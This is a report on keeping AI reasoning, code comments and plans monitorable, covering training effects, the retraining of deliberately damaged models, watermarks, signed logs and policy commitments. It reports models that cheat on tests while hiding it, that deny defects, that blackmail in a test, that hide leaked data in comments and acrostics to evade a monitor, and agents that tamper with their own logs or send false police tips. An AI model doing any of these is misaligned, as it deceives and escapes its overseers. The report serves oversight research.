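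Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, the *teacher*. Filtering out bad answers first may not stop the model from picking up the teacher's bad habits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) traced two unwanted traits of a Gemini model, confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, the traits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were deleted.

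The researchers did not test readability, but a teacher that leaves things out of its reasoning might pass on that habit too, and deleting its least readable answers might not help. The effect could also be useful, because Engels and Nanda point out that a desirable behavior is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has it. Coding habits may spread in the same way. Several developers now train models on code that an earlier model has rewritten, so if that earlier model began to comment less, its successors might too.

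### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) covers several of these influences together. The researchers studied two model abilities that could reduce monitorability: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling the reasoning when told to. They did not measure monitorability itself.

Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. RL and model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable.

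The researchers judged pretraining by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better able to do without written reasoning. This is awkward for developers because lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining.

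The results conflict with OpenAI's March 2026 finding that control was weak and fell with more RL. The most likely explanation is that the effect of RL depends on the model and on what the training rewards. The results are compatible with OpenAI's December 2025 finding, because a model can become able to hide its reasoning and still write it openly. The two abilities can therefore grow before monitorability falls, and OpenAI itself calls them imperfect proxies.

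In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute also reports that, in its tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

### Training a model to be monitorable

Keeping graders away from the reasoning prevents one kind of damage but doesn't repair existing damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how well it predicts the output that follows. Earlier attempts to reward the success of a monitor brought limited and inconsistent gains, and with that reward the model might learn to satisfy that particular monitor.

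In information-theoretic terms, they increase the *conditional mutual information* between the chain of thought *Z* and the output *O*, given the prompt *X*. This is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who has already seen the prompt.

To estimate it, the researchers have the model make *n* attempts at the same prompt *x*, each with a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*. They then calculate how likely each output would have been after each of the *n* chains of thought. The reward for attempt *i* is

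*r*<sub>i</sub> = (1/|*o*<sub>i</sub>|) × [log *π*(*o*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>i</sub>) − log((1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> *π*(*o*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>k</sub>))],

where *π* is the probability that the model gives to an output and |*o*<sub>i</sub>| is the output's length in tokens. The first term in the square brackets is high if the attempt's own reasoning makes its output likely. The second is high if any of the chains of thought would have done so.

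For example, suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question four times. One of its answers has a probability of 0.80 after its own chain of thought and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.80/0.25), or about 1.16. If the chains of thought had been so vague that the answer was equally likely after all four, the reward would be log 1 = 0.

The reward fails to encourage a model to admit cheating if it cheats in the same way in every attempt, whatever it writes beforehand. The output is then equally likely after every chain of thought, so an honest one gets no extra reward.

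Training also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of the attempts at each prompt. Otherwise, a model could raise its average by improving reasoning that was already clear, without improving the worst cases.

### The limit on changes to outputs

A model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "Okay" before every honest program and "Hmm" before every dishonest one. The first word would then predict whether the program was honest, but no outside reader would know what the word meant.

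To discourage this, the researchers limit how far the new model *π*<sub>θ</sub> may depart from the original *π*<sub>ref</sub> in what it outputs after a given chain of thought:

maximize *R*<sub>MI</sub>(*θ*) subject to *D*<sub>χ²</sub>(*π*<sub>θ</sub> ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>) ≤ *ε*

Here *R*<sub>MI</sub> is the reward combined over the less informative attempts, *D*<sub>χ²</sub> measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and *ε* is the allowance. Suppose that after a certain chain of thought, the original model writes an honest program half the time and a dishonest one half the time. If the new model writes an honest program 75% of the time and a dishonest one 25% of the time, the difference is 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25. The experiments used allowances of 0.4 to 1.

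This keeps the meaning of the reasoning roughly fixed but leaves the model free to reason differently. The model can therefore become more monitorable in two ways. It can behave as before but describe the behavior more openly (*revelation*), or it can switch to different reasoning that leads to different behavior (*replacement*).

### What the retraining achieved

Retraining after the length penalty recovered part of the drop in the model's scores. On GPQA-Diamond, the average score had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. Retraining with an allowance of 1 recovered 56.3% of this loss, raising the score to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition math, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings. A plain reward for longer reasoning was also competitive in this experiment, so the benefit may have come largely from letting the model write more.

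In the next experiment, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model often wrote programs that passed these tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning concealed this. The researchers then compared several ways of retraining it.

| Training | Cheats | Passes honestly | Cheating that the monitor detects | False alarms |
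|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No limit on changes to outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Detection rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed most of the cheating. The larger benefit was that the model cheated much less often, which accounts for most of the fall in undetected cheating from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. Longer reasoning does not explain the improvement, since the model rewarded only for length wrote about as much. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor detected more of the cheating but raised five times as many false alarms, and the model wrote fewer honest programs.

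Before retraining, the model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the test answers built in. After retraining, its reasoning more often described the program it wrote. This is the closest the study comes to code readability, but the researchers examined the reasoning before the code, not the comments inside it.

The method also worked on the customer support model. Denials of defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. On models that nobody had deliberately damaged, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers. On one set of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter.

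The researchers checked for two shortcuts. Removing copies of the final answer from the reasoning hardly changed its monitorability. In a test on science questions, the training did not make the model meaningfully better at controlling its reasoning after they accounted for length. They haven't established whether the gains last through further training or hold for a model that actively tries to evade monitoring.

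Text can also be informative without being readable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, shows that a monitor can't work unless the reasoning carries information about the output, but that this information is not enough. Reasoning in a cipher could predict the output perfectly and still be useless to a monitor without the key. The limit on outputs discourages new ciphers but would not remove one that the original model already used.

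### Training finished answers to be checkable

Graders have to read finished answers, so developers can't keep these readable by hiding them from graders, but they can reward answers that are easy to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) estimates whether each is correct. In some rounds, the prover tries to make a wrong answer convincing, which forces the verifier to improve. Training aims for a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the honest prover and rejects every wrong solution, however persuasive.

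Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to grade-school math in 2024. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the resulting model solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to give answers that are easy to check.

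Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then turned the solver's work into a form that the verifier could check, without changing the final answer. They tested this with two small models, Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
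|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so splitting the work barely reduced accuracy. However, the comparison with the single model probably exaggerates the advantage of splitting. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its checkable solution, which could be another main cause of its low score.

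They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured during training, which could help a reader or could mean that steps were missing.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer. Faithfulness usually also requires the explanation to reflect how the solver got there, and their reward does nothing to ensure this. A translator could write a correct proof for an answer that the solver had guessed. Overseers reading the proof could confirm that the answer was right, but they would not learn that the solver had guessed it.

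Having one model translate another's output into a readable form looks more promising for code than for motives. The first model could write a working program, and the translator could add names, comments and structure. Running both versions on the same inputs would be a good, though incomplete, check that the translator had not changed the program's behavior. But if the first model had left a comment admitting a shortcut, the translator might remove it.

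### Whether weaker models can use the explanation

Kim and Lee's verifier only had to judge finished solutions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, asked whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning. They cut off a chain of thought at different points, gave the first part to a small model and let it finish the problem. *Transfer utility* is the small model's average accuracy across the cutoff points. If the small model solved 30% of problems after seeing a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, its transfer utility would be 55%.

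The researchers tested 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on math, science and logic problems. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for transfer utility. More accurate models tended to have slightly less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39), and differences in length did not explain this.

Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception. It was among the most accurate models and ranked first for transfer utility, so a capable model can still write reasoning that others can use. Brevity is not always harmful either, since Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average, about an eighth as many as OpenReasoning-32B, and ranked in the middle.

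Transfer utility helped predict whether a weak monitor could verify reasoning about math and logic, but was less informative when the reasoning depended on facts. This fits the idea behind the measure, because a weak model can follow a missing deduction once someone writes it down, but can't confirm a fact it doesn't know. Open-source reward models, which developers use as graders, did not consistently favor reasoning with high transfer utility. A developer who relies on such a grader may unknowingly train a model to produce less useful reasoning.

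### How far the evidence carries over to code

Nearly all of these experiments concern reasoning. Evidence about code comes mostly from comparing different models, not the same model before and after training. These comparisons show that commenting habits are easy to change, and even two Claude models had opposite docstring habits. But they don't show which part of training caused the differences.

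The pressures probably affect code differently:

- **Brevity.** If a length penalty covers the whole response, comments are among the cheapest things to cut, because a program passes the same tests without them. A penalty that covers only the reasoning would spare them, and might even push some of the reasoning into comments.
- **Tests.** A program's comments don't affect whether it passes, so this reward gives the model no direct reason to keep them or to make them true. Cursor's experience with reasoning in code comments shows that they can still change as a side effect.
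- **Grading.** Developers can avoid grading the reasoning, but they cannot easily avoid grading comments, because users judge the code as a whole. Any grader that marks down an admitted shortcut gives the model a reason to leave out the admission.

The last difference is the most important. Finding no incriminating comments in a model's code should reassure an overseer less than finding no incriminating reasoning, if the developer did not let graders see that reasoning during training. But comments can be compared with the code, so a developer could reward accurate ones and penalize false ones.

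### A test plan for a training change

A developer can find out whether a particular change harms readability by testing the model before and after it. The tests need three kinds of coding task, none of which the model has trained on:

1. Ordinary problems with hidden tests, which show whether the code really works.
2. Problems with a tempting shortcut, such as visible tests that are easy to cheat on or requirements that are impossible to meet. The developer has to be able to confirm independently when the model cheats.
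3. Long agent tasks in which the model keeps a plan and writes a final report, while a separate system logs its actions.

The model should attempt each task at least four times, with no instructions about style. The developer should then repeat the second group and tell the model to hide the shortcut, because a model may be open by default but good at hiding things. The thresholds in the table are suggested starting points, since no research has established the right ones.

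| What to measure | How to measure it | Result that should stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cheating | Share of confirmed cheating that neither the reasoning nor the comments disclose | A rise of 5 percentage points |
| Detection | g-mean² for monitors that see the reasoning, the code and actions, or everything | A fall of 0.05 for the monitor that sees everything, or for the reasoning monitor at similar reasoning lengths |
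| Truth of text | Share of testable claims in comments and reports that turn out to be false | Any clear rise |
| Usefulness of comments | A weaker model's success with the comments, minus its success without them | A loss of a quarter of the benefit |
| Worst cases | Lowest coverage and legibility among the four attempts at each task | A clear fall, even if the average holds steady |

The measure of usefulness adapts an experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which a strong model's comments raised a weaker model's success rate by 17.2 percentage points. A change that cut this benefit to below 12.9 points would fail the standard in the table. A drop in the number of comments would not by itself be a reason to stop, since the model may have dropped only those that repeated the code.

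The developer should also count how often the model cheats. If cheating falls sharply, as it did in the retraining experiment, the remaining cases may be unusually hard to detect, so the detection rate could fall even though the model has improved. The share of all attempts that contain undetected cheating shows whether the drop in cheating outweighs the drop in detection.

The developer needs a large sample to detect a small change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in silent cheating from 10% to 15%, the developer needs nearly 700 confirmed cases both before and after. A rise as large as Google's, from 11.2% to 36.4%, would be obvious with 200. The developer should also train the model twice with different random seeds, because a difference no larger than the gap between the two runs is not evidence of harm.

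Developers also need to check that the tests work. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that OpenAI's evaluations could detect simple models that researchers had trained to obscure their reasoning. A developer can train such a model and check that the whole procedure catches it. If the procedure misses it, a good result for the real model means little.

No practical test of this kind would reliably find the case that worries Redwood. If a model makes a certain admission in one attempt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none, so its absence from a sample taken after training proves nothing. The developer should search the much larger training logs for such admissions and check whether attempts containing them scored lower. An automated scan should also confirm that no grader could read the reasoning.

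Finally, the developer should reserve some of the tasks until the end. Trying 20 versions of a change and keeping the one with the best readability score puts mild optimization pressure on that score. If the final version fails on the reserved tasks, the developer can find out which reward caused the damage by repeating the training with one reward removed at a time, as Google did by hiding the reasoning from the grader.

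## Deciding whether providers should preserve readability on purpose

Developers can use tests like these to detect when a training change has made code and plans harder to follow. The provider, the company that offers the model to users, decides how much effort to put into preventing that. The options range from leaving the model's style alone to adding marks that identify its work.

### From leaving the style alone to training for it

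Leaving the readable style alone requires nothing from providers, and it helps everyone who reads the code for as long as the style lasts. But the style can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. In Barkhordar and Thapa's comparison, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always wrote docstrings and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever did. A team that switched from Haiku to Opus could have lost nearly all its docstrings, and a detection rule that relied on them would have started missing files.

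With a little more effort, a provider can avoid rewards that erode readability. It could exclude comments and plan files from length penalties and check that graders don't mark down code whose comments disclose a shortcut. This uses more tokens and requires the provider to keep auditing its graders, since even OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule against grading reasoning. Overseers gain the most because they depend on honest disclosures more than malware analysts do. The approach doesn't help when readability declines for reasons other than rewards, such as the better pretraining that OpenAI expects to make reasoning harder to monitor.

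A provider can also measure readability and publish the results. Korbak and colleagues called for this in 2025, but only for reasoning. According to Constantin's summary of their paper, they recommended that developers build standard evaluations, report the results and limitations in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. For code, a provider could publish the share of testable comments that are false and the share of cheating that is disclosed in comments. This would take computing time and staff, and bad results would cause some embarrassment. Customers could compare models before buying, and security companies would learn of a change in style before their rules stopped working.

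Publishing readability scores also has risks. A provider that competes on a published score has a reason to train for it, though the provider could reduce this risk by publishing overall results and keeping the test tasks private. Models may also react to what they learn about monitoring. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less.

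Training for readability takes more work still. *Monitorability Is Trainable* shows that models can be trained to make their reasoning more readable, but this can reduce accuracy, an effect called the legibility tax. Rewarding accurate comments would help programmers and overseers more than analysts trying to identify which model wrote the code. If every provider trained to the same standard, their models' code would look more alike, which would make attribution harder.

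A carelessly designed reward for comments would produce many of little value, and the extra text would leave more room to hide things. In one test, OpenAI's models had a secret side task of leaking confidential quarterly figures. Astra usually encoded the figures in the comments of a web page, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler places, such as acrostics and captions. A monitor caught Astra more often because its encoded comments were conspicuous. A grader that rewards comments should at least penalize any that a reader can't understand.

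### Commit labels, signed logs and watermarks

Providers can add deliberate clues to where code came from, beyond the accidental ones in a model's style. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, argues that when an AI causes harm, nobody can be held accountable until someone identifies the AI responsible. This is difficult because AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and a single agent may consist of several instances running on different models.

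The easiest mark to add is a label on a commit, a saved change in a project's history. A coding agent can add a line to the commit's description naming the tool and the model. Colleagues can then see which changes need a closer look, and researchers can count them, as they did for *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. But an attacker has no reason to keep the line, and anyone who can edit the description can delete it or add a false one naming another company's model.

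A signed log is more useful for investigating what an agent did. A service that the agent can't alter records each command as it happens. For every entry, the service computes a digital fingerprint from the new text and the previous entry's fingerprint, then signs the result with a secret key. If someone later alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones change and no longer match their signatures. The service should also send copies elsewhere, because if someone deleted the most recent entries, the remaining ones would still match. The log helps overseers and investigators, and the main burden is running a separate service and protecting its key.

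The service has to be separate because agents may tamper with their own records, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. It also has to observe the agent's commands directly. A signature proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the service signed it, so if the agent reports its own commands, it can report a false one and the service will sign it.

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to the model's choice of tokens. In a common design, a secret key and the previous token divide all possible next tokens into a green half and a red half, with a new division at every step. The provider raises the scores of the green tokens by an amount *δ* before the model chooses. If the green tokens had a total probability of *G*, their new probability is

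*G*′ = *G*e<sup>δ</sup> / (*G*e<sup>δ</sup> + 1 − *G*).

With *δ* = 1, a 50% chance of a green token becomes about 73%. Readers notice nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does, because the rules of the programming language dictate many of the tokens. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a line needs a colon, and the colon is red. The same boost raises the chance of a green token only from 1% to 2.7%. A checker can therefore count only the positions where the model had a real choice, which it estimates by running a model over the code. If there are *N* such positions and *g* of them are green, the strength of the evidence is

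*z* = (*g* − *N*/2) / √(*N*/4).

The table gives expected results for hypothetical programs in which a quarter of the tokens were free choices.

| Program | Free choices | Green | *z* | Chance that unmarked code scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 50 | 36.5 | 3.25 | About 1 in 1,750 |
| 800 tokens | 200 | 146 | 6.5 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 800 tokens, half the choices rewritten | 200 | 123 | 3.25 | About 1 in 1,750 |

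Rewriting half of the free choices makes the long program as hard to recognize as one a quarter as long. A 1 in 1,750 chance of a false match may be good enough for a single suspicious file, but a search through a million unmarked files would produce about 570 false matches.

Real edits can do more damage to a watermark. A minifier deletes comments and shortens names, which are the parts of a program where a model has the most freedom in choosing tokens. Changing a token also changes which tokens count as green or red at the next position. A designer can keep the watermark out of comments, but that leaves fewer positions to count.

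*Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*, a review of research on AI and malware by Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025), describes MCGMark, a watermark for tracing code that a model has written. In tests on the model DeepSeek-Coder, its designers embedded the watermark while maintaining the quality of the code. The review calls the method robust, but successful embedding is not evidence that a watermark would survive a determined attacker. DeepSeek-Coder also has open weights, so a criminal could download it and run it without any watermark.

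The provider must also decide who may check for the watermark. If it keeps the key secret, victims and security companies have to ask the provider to check each file. If it publishes the key, attackers can edit their code until the watermark disappears, or add the watermark to code the model never wrote.

Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model that wrote the code, so a photo backup script and a ransomware program from the same model would carry the same mark, whatever their purpose. Claude writes most of Anthropic's own code, so a search of the company's computers for Claude's watermark would find mostly legitimate work. A watermark is more useful after a defender has found malicious code by other means, because it identifies which provider investigators should ask for records.

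### What outsiders would lose

Comments and plans can reach people who have no access to the model. A model's reasoning normally stays with its provider, but comments remain in the source code until someone removes them. Analysts at Unit 42 and Check Point did not need a provider's cooperation to read such text. Unit 42 could quote a model's remarks from TuxBot's files without knowing which company's model had written them, and Check Point used documents on an open server to learn how VoidLink's developer had worked.

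Preserving this text should also take less work than creating a new source of evidence, because it already has other uses. Programmers want code they can maintain, and agents need notes to continue long jobs. A provider that stopped its models from writing plans would make its agents worse.

A provider might also want to keep finished work readable as a second source of evidence as reasoning becomes less informative. Finished work is a poor substitute for reasoning, but letting both become less informative at once would be a mistake.

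Preserving readability helps only if someone reads the text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, which concludes that the company's current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running that system on the agents at the time. Data & Society (2026) points out that ordinary users often find it very hard to oversee agents. Builders can make an agent's work easier to inspect, but the organizations that deploy it determine whether anyone has the time and authority to act on what they find.

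### Objections to preserving it

Attackers can avoid the default by asking for code without comments, stripping the comments out or running an open-weight model whose style they have changed. *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks*, from the security company ReliaQuest, predicts that most attackers will almost certainly learn to clean up the signs that are easy to fix, such as leftover Markdown, curly quotation marks and comments that explain too much. The company expects patterns across a whole campaign to last longer. To hide 40 nearly identical malicious files that reached different victims at about the same time, for example, attackers would have to change how they work.

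This objection is convincing about skilled attackers, and it is a good reason not to build defenses on comments. It applies less to careless attackers, who may leave comments in because removing them is an extra step. ReliaQuest also warns that many security teams can't yet connect events across their systems well enough to see the longer-lasting patterns, so the easy signs may remain useful to them for a while. The objection barely affects overseers, because they choose the model and write its instructions.

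Clear documentation can also help an unskilled attacker. Someone who can't read code might use the comments to find the line with the target's address and change it. Li and colleagues found that programmers stayed closer to AI-written solutions when these had comments, so comments could help attackers too. But an attacker with access to a chatbot can paste in an uncommented script and ask what each part does, so making everyone's code less clear would slow them down by only a minute or so. Providers have better ways to prevent misuse, such as refusing the request or suspending the account.

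A harder objection to preserving readability is that a company whose agents write plausible comments may feel that it understands its software and put off building controls that don't depend on those comments. Thoughtworks' *Code you don't understand is a liability you can't defend* argues that models now produce code faster than people can come to understand it. The consultancy wants companies to enforce limits through tests that block faulty changes, strict boundaries between parts of a system, and measurements of how the system behaves while running. A rule that blocks an unsafe change works even if the agent ignores an instruction to be careful.

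Thoughtworks is right that a comment can't stop anything, but an accurate one can help a person write a test that does, so a company can use both. The danger is relying on the comment itself as a safeguard. To avoid this, a company can periodically delete the comments from a sample of code and check whether its tests and monitors still catch planted faults.

### What 20% more output costs

Users of coding agents usually pay by the token, so they pay for every comment and plan. Suppose an agent would write 500,000 tokens for a job if it left out comments and plans, and that including them adds 20%, or 100,000 tokens. The agent also rereads its files as it works. Assume it would read 40 million tokens without the extra text, and rereads each extra token 20 times.

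Prices vary between models and change often. This example assumes $25 per million tokens written and $0.50 per million tokens reread from a *cache*, a temporary store of text that the model has already processed.

| | Cost without comments and plans | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $12.50 | $2.50 |
| Rereading | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $32.50 | $3.50 |

The bill rises by about 11%, not 20%, because much of it is for reading. At $100 an hour, the extra $3.50 equals about two minutes of a programmer's time. The extra text is worth it if it saves a reviewer more than that on a job that produced half a million tokens, which seems likely when the text is accurate. Without the cache, at $5 per million tokens read, the extra cost would be $12.50, or seven and a half minutes of the programmer's time.

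The case for preserving readability is weaker when nobody reviews the work. A company that runs 10,000 such jobs a day would pay about $12.8 million a year for the extra text, whether or not anyone read it. The agent also needs time to write the text, almost 17 minutes for 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second.

Some of this overhead is avoidable. OpenAI points out that overseers can save follow-up questions to a model for the cases that need a closer look. A company could likewise ask for full comments only on the code that its monitors flag. But the model would then be explaining the code after the fact, possibly without the context in which it made its choices. Short notes about important decisions, written at the time, would preserve that context with much less than 20% overhead.

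Constantin reports that OpenAI puts the compute overhead of monitoring its own systems at 20%. A provider that accepts that much overhead for monitoring has little reason to save money by making the monitored text less clear.

Given the drawbacks and objections, providers should preserve readability selectively. They should avoid training rewards that penalize honest comments, and they should measure whether comments are true and publish the results. Both steps take little effort and help overseers even if every attacker adapts. Training models to write more comments is harder to justify than training them to write accurate ones. Agents with access to important systems should have signed logs. Watermarks are worth adding where a provider runs the model itself, but the attackers who most want to avoid identification can avoid them.

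### What companies and governments have promised

In the Astra system card, OpenAI promises to maintain monitorability and writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. The card gives no figure for that limit, so outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI also leaves itself free to use other methods, such as monitoring the model's internal signals or having the model confess to misbehavior.

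This commitment covers code and plans only indirectly. OpenAI's monitors read outputs and commands as well as reasoning, and in its March 2026 study OpenAI listed code review by AI agents among its layers of defense. But the commitment is to detect misbehavior, and it does not include keeping comments accurate or plans readable. OpenAI could meet it with a monitor that reads internal signals, which would not help a company that has only the finished code.

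Some OpenAI employees want companies to agree on shared limits. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improving AI, argued that such limits are in everyone's interest because they would prevent a race to the bottom. A provider that acted alone would have a slower or more expensive model than its competitors. Preserving comments in code would also put a lone provider at a disadvantage, but a smaller one, and its users would get something in return.

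O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, published in November by the legal site Lawfare, argue that developers must not gain capability by making AI harder to scrutinize. They link this to accountability, citing the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, and a case in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Their principle is broad enough to include code and plans, since investigators of such incidents need to know what an agent did and why. No one has adopted the standard they propose.

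The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more specific reporting rules. As Constantin describes them, companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safeguards and external evaluators' findings. It must also include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can assess the work themselves.

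If an evaluation involves programming, those samples would presumably include code and perhaps plans. An official could then check whether the comments were clear and matched the program. However, five samples would usually miss a rare problem. If 5% of a model's programs contained a false comment, a set of five would include none 77% of the time. Requiring companies to show outputs also doesn't require them to keep the outputs readable.

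GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains another part of the report, in which signatories must describe how they intend a model that poses systemic risks to behave. A provider could use this description to commit to having the model write accurate comments and honest plans, and others could then test the model against it.

Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code. The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as safety components of regulated products, to keep logs of events, which would help an investigator even if the model wrote no comments. According to *The National Law Review*, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems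 until at least December 2027.

Britain is relying on voluntary practice. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it does not seek to impose requirements on leading developers, but wants to help establish practices that could later become formal standards. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, which includes code and plans. By contrast, a sample safety framework from METR lists among its safeguards chain-of-thought transparency, which covers only reasoning.

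Data & Society comes closest to asking for readable artifacts. It recommends that builders make it easier for users to connect an agent's final output to the work that produced it. For a coding agent, that could mean linking each change to the step of the plan it carries out, the test that checked it and the log entry that recorded it. A reader could then check a code comment against the record without trusting the model's account.
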